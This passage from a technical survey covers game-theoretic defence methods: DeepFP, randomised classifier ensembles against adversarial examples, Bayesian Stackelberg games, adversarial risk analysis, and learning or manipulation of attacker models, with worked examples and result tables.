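OptGradFP can only produce distributions of the shape its formula allows. If the best patrol follows an arch of dense trees, a single bell-shaped distribution per coordinate fits it badly. *DeepFP for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Action Spaces* (Kamra, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor, DeepFP, which feeds random numbers into a network that outputs an action. The actions can therefore follow almost any distribution.

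Such a network produces samples but not their probabilities, which rules out the policy gradient. DeepFP therefore trains another network to predict payoffs, and uses its slope to improve the actions. In the forest game, each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker's network turns random noise into stopping points.
2. The defender looks at three past attacks from the memory and places her guards greedily where they would catch the most valuable lumberjacks.
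3. The players play the game, and the algorithm stores the actions and payoffs.
4. The payoff network trains on stored games.
5. The attacker's network takes one gradient step to raise its predicted payoff against stored guard positions.

Moving a guard slightly usually catches nobody new, so the defender's utility has zero slope almost everywhere, and she therefore uses a greedy rule. Her final mixed strategy is the memory itself, and she patrols by drawing one of its placements at random.

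Kamra and colleagues don't prove that DeepFP converges. The closest existing theorem requires the best responses to become exact over time, and those of trained networks may never do so. However, DeepFP found the known equilibria of two simple games.

They tested it against a stronger attacker, an evolutionary search that played 150,000 to 300,000 games per evaluation. With one guard and one lumberjack, they could also divide the forest into 1,440 cells and solve a linear program. The linear program's patrols were generally the hardest to exploit, followed by DeepFP's. With more guards, the linear program was impractical to solve. The table gives the attacker's payoff in those cases.

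| Forest | Guards and lumberjacks | DeepFP | OptGradFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense patch in the centre | 2 each | 153 | 213 |
| Dense arch | 2 each | 135 | 187 |
| Dense arch | 3 each | 138 | 190 |
| Nearly uniform, with one treeless sector | 2 each | 54 | 49 |

DeepFP did better than OptGradFP where the trees were concentrated and slightly worse on the nearly uniform forest. It took 0.64 hours on average for 40,000 rounds, compared with 23 hours for OptGradFP. Both methods can get stuck. In a forest with three separate patches of trees, a single guard often ended up protecting only one.

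Petrova, Durkota and colleagues report a similar pattern in a game about detecting stolen data. Their trained network was harder to exploit than a discretised linear program, and it scaled to higher dimensions.

Choosing the weights of a model is a much larger problem. Each player in the forest chooses at most 16 numbers, whereas ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, has about 11 million weights. A noise-to-action network would need 11 million outputs to generate one such classifier, and a memory of 40,000 of them would take up about 1.8 terabytes.

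### Randomised classifiers

Research on classifiers mostly avoids this problem by mixing only a few networks. The defender trains two to four classifiers and, for each input, picks one at random to answer. This is called a *randomised ensemble*, whereas an ordinary ensemble combines the answers of all its members.

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who moves data points by a limited distance and incurs a small penalty for each point he moves, or for how far he moves it. They prove that this game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The attacker moves only points near the boundary between the classes, because moving any others would incur the penalty without any gain. The defender's best reply is to change how she classifies the region where those points land, and his attack is then no longer optimal.

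The lack of a pure Nash equilibrium doesn't by itself rule out a best single classifier to commit to, since a game without one can still have a Stackelberg solution. But Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any single classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better. The mixture uses the original classifier most of the time and otherwise uses the best reply to the optimal attack on the original.

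The proof relies heavily on the attacker's penalty for moving a point, λ. The theorem gives the second classifier a probability below λ, so the attacker would gain less from fooling that classifier alone than it would lose to the penalty. As the penalty shrinks, the defender must give the second classifier a smaller probability, which reduces the defender's guaranteed gain.

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium if both sides randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues answer this for an attacker without a penalty in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). They prove that the value of the game is then the same whichever side moves first. An optimal randomised attack always exists, and the defender can get as close to her optimum as she likes.

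They motivate randomisation with a small example. Half the data has label −1 and lies at 0. The other half has label +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Against either one alone, the attacker can make every output wrong. If the defender picks between the two classifiers with equal probability, the attacker has to move each point at 0 either left or right, which fools only one of the two classifiers. The error rate falls from 1 to 3/4.

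In this example, randomising beats each of the two classifiers but not a simple deterministic combination of them. Averaging their scores gives a classifier that always answers −1, which is wrong only half the time whatever the attacker does.

Meunier and colleagues also describe cases where a single classifier is enough, such as when the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex, or when the classes in the data are far enough apart. A loss that counts mistakes is not convex, so these results do not rule out a benefit from randomisation in image classification.

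Finding the best probabilities for a fixed list of classifiers is a convex problem. With L classifiers, losses between 0 and 1, and T steps, the algorithm of Meunier and colleagues has a gap from the optimum of at most 2√L/√T plus twice the error in the computed attack's losses. For four classifiers and 10,000 steps, the first term is 0.04. The attack is again the hard part, because computing the best one is usually NP-hard.

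*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) makes the game finite by listing known attacks and defences, then solves it with a linear program. The solution is optimal against the listed attacks, but a new attack can do better.

### Measured gains and the attacks behind them

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two classifiers for CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially and the second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. The mixture uses the first with probability 80% and the second with probability 20%. The table shows accuracy in percent, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

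| Dataset | Method | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture | 80 | 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 58 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixture | 56 | 40 |

The PGD attack had access to both classifiers and their probabilities, but the 55% accuracy is still hard to believe. Suppose the adversarially trained classifier is as robust in the mixture as it is alone. An attacker who targets only this classifier then leaves the mixture with an accuracy of at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. An attacker who chooses a target for each image can do better. If he can always fool the classifier with ordinary training, he attacks it on the 42% of images where the robust one withstands attack, and attacks the robust one on the other 58%. The mixture's accuracy is then at most 0.42 × 80% + 0.58 × 20%, or about 45%.

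Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that testing randomised ensembles with adaptive PGD gives a false sense of security. They propose an attack, ARC, that works in cases where PGD fails. Across several datasets and network types, they found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained model.

In the small example with data at −1, 0 and 1, an attack that follows the average loss can fail. At 0, one classifier's loss rises to the left and the other's rises at the same rate to the right, so the average has zero slope. A gradient attack that starts there does not move and fools neither classifier, although a move of 1 in either direction would fool one of them.

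Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain on CIFAR-10. Their mixtures of adversarially trained networks beat a single such network by a little over one percentage point when attacked with an adapted version of APGD, using 100 steps and five restarts. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setting and warned that it was difficult to draw precise conclusions.

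On some images, an attacker can fool either of two classifiers, but not both with the same change. An equal mix of the two is right half the time on these images, while each classifier alone is always wrong. On images where only one classifier is robust, the mix is also right half the time, which is worse than using the robust one. The mix therefore beats both classifiers only if the share of images of the first kind exceeds the difference between the classifiers' accuracies under attack. If both are 45% accurate under attack and that share is 10%, the mix reaches 50%. Mixing a robust classifier with a fragile one rarely meets this condition.

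*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), a follow-up by Dbouk and Shanbhag, is more favourable to randomised ensembles. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for them to be useful, and limits on what they can achieve. It also gives an efficient way to find the best probabilities and a boosting algorithm that trains the classifiers to work as a mixture.

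### Seeing the odds and seeing the draw

All these gains require that the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. As with the airport guard, randomising gains the defender nothing if the attacker sees the result before he acts. In the opening example, he would see −1 or 1, copy it and leave her with a payoff of 0.

A company that runs its classifiers on its own servers can hide which one it will use by drawing a new one at random for every query. But the attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If an altered image fools one of two equally likely classifiers, it succeeds half the time, and ten attempts give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter may have thousands of attempts, whereas an airport attacker usually has only one.

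Released weights have no such protection, even if the developer publishes several models to choose among at random, because an attacker would use whichever model suited him.

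## When the defender does not know what the attacker wants

Most of the methods so far need the attacker's utility u_A, which a real defender rarely knows. She can put a probability distribution over what he might want, or try to learn his utility by watching him. But an attacker who knows she is learning can mislead her.

### A prior over attackers

The Bayesian Stackelberg game, which modelled unknown attackers at the airport, has the same form when the choices are continuous. The defender solves:

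maximise Σ_k p_k u_D(α, β_k*(α)) over α,

where p_k is the probability of attacker type k and β_k*(α) is that type's best response.

Suppose that in the one-coordinate game with u_D = −7α − β², the attacker responds with β = kα, where k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average of k² is 1.25, so the defender's best choice is α = −2.8, which gives her 9.8 on average. If she planned for the average attacker, k = 1, she would choose −3.5 and get 9.2. If she could learn his type before committing, her average would rise to 27.2. Learning his type therefore adds 17.4 to her average payoff here, while planning for both types rather than the average one adds only 0.6.

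At each outer step, a gradient method solves one attacker problem per type and adds up the results, instead of considering every combination of the types' responses as the finite method does. The run of the wine game that took 131.6 seconds with one attacker would take about 3.7 hours with 100 types, or less on parallel processors.

If the types form a continuum, the defender can draw a sample and treat it as the whole population. *Exploiting the polyhedral geometry of stochastic linear bilevel programming* (2022) describes this approach for linear games, where the size of the resulting problem depends on the number of samples. She can also draw one new type at every step and let the noise average out over many steps. Each step then takes little computation, but she needs more steps.

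The prior may be an estimate. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, there are K types, and each estimated probability is within ε of the true one. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) shows that a leader can then ignore types with a probability of at most 3ε and still underestimate the utility of a commitment by at most 4Kε, which is 0.04 with ten types and ε = 0.001.

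Averaging over types can also smooth out a jump in the defender's expected utility, but a gradient method may still miss the resulting slope. In the earlier example of a jump, let the attacker's utility be (α − k)β, with k uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. He plays β = 1 if α exceeds k and β = −1 otherwise. The defender's expected utility is now −2α − α² for α between −0.5 and 0.5. Its slope is −2 − 2α, and her best choice is α = −0.5, which gives her 0.75. But each sampled type's response is constant except at its jump, so each sample gives her a slope of only −2α. If she follows the average of these slopes, she stops at α = 0, where her expected utility is 0, however many types she samples.

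### Adversarial risk analysis

David Ríos Insua, Jesús Rios and David Banks proposed *adversarial risk analysis* (ARA) in 2009 as a way to advise one player without assuming that she knows the other's utility. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), ARA departs from standard game theory because people often do not behave as that theory prescribes, and because a player usually doesn't know her opponent's utility, beliefs or resources.

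The defender typically picks a formula for the attacker's utility and another for his beliefs, and puts a distribution on their parameters, as *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) describes. For each commitment α, she then does the following:

1. Draw a utility function and a set of beliefs for the attacker.
2. Find his best attack on α if he had them.
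3. Repeat this many times and use the frequencies of the attacks as a forecast.
4. Compute her expected utility under the forecast.

She chooses the α with the highest expected utility.

*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a company chooses a security level from 0 to 9 and a hacker decides whether to attack. A successful attack costs the company €7 million. Each security level costs another €50,000. Attacks succeed 10% of the time at level 7, 5% at level 8 and 1% at level 9. The hacker gains €1.97 million if he succeeds and loses €0.53 million if he fails. His utility is exp(e × gain in millions), where a larger e means he is more willing to take risks.

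Staying away gives the hacker a utility of 1. If e = 1, attacking gives him 1.25 at level 7 and 0.92 at level 8, so a company that knows e = 1 buys level 8. But a hacker with e above about 1.15 still attacks at level 8. If e is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, about 42% of hackers are above that threshold. ARA recommends level 9, which deters nearly all of them for another €50,000.

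Ekin and colleagues also made the hacker's beliefs about his chances uncertain. Level 9 remained the best choice even when they made the variance of those beliefs more than 50 times larger. Level 8 was much less stable. They perturbed the hacker's utility and beliefs 10,000 times, solved each game as if the company knew those values, and found that level 8 was best in only 25% of the games.

When the attacker sees the defender's choice, ARA and the Bayesian Stackelberg game lead to the same calculation, but the distribution means something different in each. In the Bayesian game it is a prior that both players share, whereas in ARA it is the defender's own opinion, which the attacker needn't agree with or even know.

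### Sampling decisions in proportion to their utility

*Augmented probability simulation* (APS) finds the best commitment without gradients. It treats the defender's choice as a random variable and samples better choices more often. Ekin and colleagues extended it from single decisions to games.

Let θ be the random outcome of an attack, and suppose the defender's utility u_D(α, θ) is always positive. APS samples α, β and θ together from a distribution proportional to:

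u_D(α, θ) × p(θ | α, β) × p(β | α),

where the last factor is her forecast of the attack. For a given α, the sum of this expression over all attacks and outcomes is her expected utility. The samples of α therefore follow a distribution proportional to expected utility, and its peak is the best commitment.

The defender can't usually sample from this distribution directly, so she uses the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, which moves through the space at random:

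1. Propose a commitment α′ near the current α.
2. Draw a utility function and beliefs for the attacker, and find his best attack β′ on α′.
3. Draw an outcome θ′ of that attack.
4. Move to α′ with probability u_D(α′, θ′)/u_D(α, θ), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, stay at α.

The defender discards the early samples and looks for the point where the rest are densest. The second step runs the same algorithm for the attacker, with his utility instead of hers.

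If two commitments have expected utilities of 1 and 0.99, the algorithm visits them almost equally often, so the defender can hardly tell which is better. She can fix this by drawing H outcomes for each commitment and multiplying the H utility ratios in the fourth step. The algorithm then visits commitments in proportion to their expected utility raised to the power H. With H = 100, the better commitment gets 2.7 times as many visits as the other, and with H = 1,000, about 23,000 times as many.

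A large H also makes the algorithm less likely to cross a dip in utility, so it can get stuck on a lower peak. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by starting with a small H and raising it gradually. When the defender is unsure about the attacker, she must also simulate a separate attack for each of the H outcomes, unless she has computed the forecasts beforehand.

Ekin and colleagues compared APS with plain Monte Carlo, which puts a grid over the choices and averages random outcomes at each grid point. In their test, each player chose one number between 0 and 1, and the defender knew the attacker's utility. "Samples" refers to the defender's part of the calculation.

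| Grid spacing | Monte Carlo samples | Monte Carlo time | APS samples | H | APS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.007 s | 60 | 900 | 0.24 s |
| 0.01 | 717,000 | 13.5 s | 300 | 6,000 | 2.46 s |

APS was slower than Monte Carlo on the coarse grid and about five times faster on the fine one. It used only 300 samples, but each required 6,000 outcomes, or 1.8 million in total. At a spacing of 0.001, Monte Carlo gave no stable answer even with ten million samples, but Ekin and colleagues report no APS time for that spacing. They also write that Monte Carlo slowed by a factor of 200 between the two grids, but the times in the table give a factor of about 1,900, so one of these figures must be wrong.

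APS has been recommended for large decision spaces because its number of samples doesn't depend on the number of possible choices. That is true of the formula for the sample count, but the number of steps needed to find the peak can still grow with the dimension. Suppose the defender's expected utility is 2 in a good region that spans a tenth of the range of every variable, and 1 everywhere else. In d dimensions, the good region fills only 10^−d of the space. For the algorithm to spend even half its time there, H has to be about 3.3d, which is 37 for the 11 weights in the wine game and about 119,000 for the attacker's 35,893 coordinates. Even with such an H, random proposals must first find the region without guidance, because the expected utility is the same everywhere outside it.

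Ekin and colleagues acknowledge that the peak is harder to identify in high dimensions and suggest annealing, but their tests have only one decision variable per player. In their largest case study, a company chooses among 40 levels of protection against attacks that flood its website with traffic, and a competitor chooses how many days to attack, from 0 to 30. They forecast 30 days of attacks if the company has no protection and none if it has 15 gigabits per second, so they recommend that level as the cheapest deterrent. APS is most useful for problems like this one, with few variables, random outcomes and no usable gradient.

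### Classifiers that allow for an uncertain attacker

*Adversarial classification* (2018) applied adversarial risk analysis to classifiers by drawing random utilities for the attacker and finding his best attack for each draw. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to more kinds of classifier and tested it on malware. The classifier receives a program that an attacker may have disguised and has to infer the original. It draws possible originals from clean data, simulates an attack on each, and keeps those whose attacked version resembles the program it received. It then averages its predictions over the originals it kept.

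Each program had 76 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could change one. The ordinary classifier's accuracy was 68% on unaltered programs and 52% under attack. A simple defence that treated every program one change away as equally likely to be the original also scored 52%, while the ARA defence scored 66%. The test favoured the ARA defence because the defender's distributions were narrow and centred on the attacker's true utilities and beliefs.

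The approach is impractical for images, since a simulated attack almost never reproduces the image the defender received. For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues therefore simulate attacks during training instead. They add noise to each step of the attack and choose the step size and the number of steps at random. On handwritten digits, a small network trained this way was more robust than one given ordinary adversarial training.

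*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) puts such defences in a common framework, with ordinary adversarial training as the limiting case in which the defender is certain of the attack. The table shows accuracy on digits and prediction error on wine scores, with and without a 50-step PGD attack.

| Defence | Digits, unaltered | Digits, attacked | Wine error, unaltered | Wine error, attacked |
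|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.75 | 15.19 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 0.76 | 6.46 |
| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Training on attacks from a second network | 96% | 60% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Inferring the original at test time | 89% | 81% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The adversarial training in this comparison used a one-step attack. Models trained this way often fail against multi-step attacks, so the table overstates the advantage over adversarial training at its best. Randomness did help, since adding noise to the same one-step attack raised accuracy on attacked digits from 14% to 67%. The mixture was also trained on PGD, so its result does not show how it would perform against an unfamiliar attack. The last method was the most accurate on attacked digits, but it needs the whole training set to make predictions.

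### Learning from past attacks

A defender with records of past attacks can fit a model that predicts attacks and then optimise against it. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder et al., 2019) shows that predictive accuracy is the wrong aim when fitting this model, because equally accurate models can lead to very different losses for the defender.

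Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 0.7 and 0.3 to the attacker, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. She covers each target with probability proportional to her estimate of its worth to him. If she estimates 0.6 and 0.4, he attacks the first target and succeeds 40% of the time. If she estimates 0.8 and 0.2, he attacks the second and succeeds 80% of the time. Both pairs of estimates are off by 0.1 per target, but her expected loss is 0.4 with the first pair and 0.8 with the second.

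Perrault and colleagues train a neural network to maximise the defender's expected utility. The network predicts how attractive each target is, an optimiser computes the best coverage against those predictions, and training adjusts the network so that this coverage does better against the attacks in the data.

To train a model of the attacker on the defender's resulting payoff, we need to estimate how attackers would have responded to coverage that the defender never used. Perrault and colleagues assume that the probability of an attack on target i is proportional to exp(wc_i + φ_i), where c_i is the target's coverage, φ_i is its attractiveness and w is a negative number. Every target then has some chance of being attacked, so if w is known, the defender can estimate each φ_i from past attacks, up to a shared constant, and predict the attacks under different coverage. Training also needs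 the derivative of the best coverage with respect to the model's predictions. The defender's problem isn't convex, so Perrault and colleagues fit a quadratic approximation around the solution and differentiate that.

The tests compared game-focused training with the two-stage approach on 88 games in which people had played the attacker. Half the games had 8 targets and 3 guards, and half had 24 targets and 9 guards. Each had 30 to 45 recorded attacks. Game-focused training improved the defender's utility by up to 33% with 8 targets and up to 66% with 24. The difference was statistically significant for 24 targets and borderline for 8. With 8 targets and fewer than ten training games, game-focused training had no advantage.

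The game-focused model led to better decisions even though its predictions were worse, with cross-entropy on new games 2% to 20% higher than the two-stage model's. In simulations, its errors were concentrated on targets that hardly affected the defender's utility. The two-stage approach caught up in simulations with more data.

A defender can also predict her payoff without modeling the attacker. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) train a network to predict the payoff directly from the defender's strategy. For one of their simulated attackers, the average error grew from 0.006 with 4 targets to 0.119 with 128, on payoffs between −1 and 1. Each game needed 5,000 past examples, most with a different defender strategy, and few real defenders have changed strategy that often.

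### Learning a continuous response

All of these attackers choose from a list, but in *Adaptive learning in two-player Stackelberg games with application to network security* (Yang, Poovendran and Hespanha, 2021), both players choose vectors. The leader assumes that the follower's response is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. She repeatedly compares his response and her cost with her predictions, corrects the weights, and takes a gradient step to lower her predicted cost.

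The defender's predicted cost provably comes within any chosen tolerance of her actual cost in finite time, and her choice approaches a stationary point of the predicted cost. If the assumed functions can't represent the attacker exactly, the tolerance must be larger than the mismatch.

A small prediction error at the defender's current choice doesn't prove that she chose well. In the one-coordinate game with the true response β = α, suppose she fits β = 0.5α − 3.5. At α = −7 this predicts β = −7, which is what she observes. Under this model, no small change in α would raise her utility, so she stays there with a utility of 0, although α = −3.5 would give her 12.25. Observing the attacker's response at a second value of α would reveal the error.

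*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) studies leaders who choose their actions partly to learn the follower's cost function. A defender can model the attacker's cost function as a weighted sum of basis functions and try to learn the weights. Yang and colleagues' guarantee that she learns them to any chosen accuracy holds only if her choices vary enough to tell different weights apart. Learning the weights takes many experiments in high dimensions, because the number of basis functions in a general model grows with the dimension as fast as the number of points in a grid.

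### Attackers who behave falsely

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning his utility can mislead her about it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B.

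If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender learns to cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. He attacks A, gaining 3/4 on average, and she loses 1/4. But if he always acts as though A were worth only 1, she learns to cover both targets equally. He can still attack A without revealing the deception, because an attacker with those values would be indifferent between the targets. His average gain doubles to 3/2, and her average loss doubles to 1/2.

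The attacker has made the defender play her *maximin strategy*, which maximises her utility if he attacks whichever target is worst for her. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker who can imitate any type always has an optimal deception that leads her to play such a strategy.

Whatever type the attacker imitates, the defender's best commitment against that type gives her at least her maximin utility, because she could always play her maximin strategy instead. The target he attacks must therefore have enough coverage to give her that utility, which in the example means at least 1/2. If he imitates an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to hers, she gives each target no more than this minimum coverage, and he can attack the one he likes best. Learning then gets her only her maximin utility, which she could have secured without any data about him.

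The defender can remedy this by committing to a *policy*, a rule that sets what she will do after learning each type. For example, whenever she learns that coverage of 1/2 and 1/2 is best, she could cover B with probability 0.49 instead. The type that the deceptive attacker imitates would then strictly prefer B, so he would have to attack B to maintain the imitation. He would gain only 0.51, less than the 3/4 he gets by being honest.

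Gan and colleagues rate a policy by the fraction of utility the defender keeps, relative to what she would get if the attacker were honest, against the worst attacker type. They first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. For security games with a finite list of types, they find the best policy in polynomial time, and under that policy every type does best by being honest. In general Stackelberg games, the problem is NP-hard. For infinite or unknown sets of types, they propose a heuristic. When several targets are equally attractive to the type being imitated, the policy randomly selects which one the attacker must hit, favouring those where an attack hurts the defender least.

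In random games, ignoring manipulation reduced the defender's utility only slightly unless the attacker could imitate a type whose interests were exactly opposed to hers. When he could, the best policy did much better than naive learning and sometimes recovered nearly all her utility. The model leaves out losses during the learning phase and assumes that the attacker keeps up the imitation forever.

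### Followers who use no-regret learning

A follower may also start without knowing how to respond, and learn over time. The follower's *regret* is the difference between what the best single choice would have earned over all rounds and what the follower earned. A no-regret method brings the average regret per round towards zero.

A defender who repeats the same commitment can then expect the attacker to play close to his best response. In the earlier game with one guard and two targets, coverage of 0.68 at target 1 makes target 2 worth 0.08 more to the attacker than target 1. Each attack on target 1 adds 0.08 to his total regret, so if his average regret is 0.008, he attacks it at most 10% of the time. The defender's average utility is then at least −0.77. Raising the coverage to 0.70 widens the gap to 0.2 and improves this guarantee to −0.73, so she should stay further from the coverage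 that makes the targets equally attractive than she would against an attacker who always plays his best response.

The guarantee can take many rounds to apply. For exponential weights, a standard no-regret method, the usual bound on average regret with n options and T rounds is the range of payoffs times √(ln n/(2T)). With two options and payoffs between 0 and 4, the bound takes about 87,000 rounds to fall to 0.008.

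The same reasoning applies to continuous choices if the attacker's utility is strongly concave, with curvature of at least μ. While the defender's commitment is fixed, the attacker's average squared distance from the best response is at most 2/μ times his average regret.

A leader who varies her choices can sometimes earn more than her Stackelberg value. In the game below, each cell lists her utility first and the follower's second.

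| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0.1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed commitment gives the leader more than 1 per round, but she can do better against a follower who always picks the column with the highest total payoff so far. She plays Up for 500 rounds, and he settles on Left. She then plays Down for 500 rounds. He leaves Left after about 50 of these and plays Right for the rest, because Middle's total is still too low. She averages 1.45 per round over the whole game. His total payoff is zero, and he has no regret because no single column would have given him a higher total.

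He could have done better by playing Middle whenever he played Right. A follower has *no swap regret* if he could not have gained by replacing one choice with another in this way. Against such a follower, the leader can't beat her Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount. Her choices in the rounds when he plays a given option form a mixed strategy, and that option is nearly a best response to it. She therefore earns at most about what she would get by committing to that mixed strategy.

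This argument turns the defender's past choices into a probability distribution. So if she chooses model weights, the limit is the value of her best randomised commitment, which can be higher than the value of committing to any single model.
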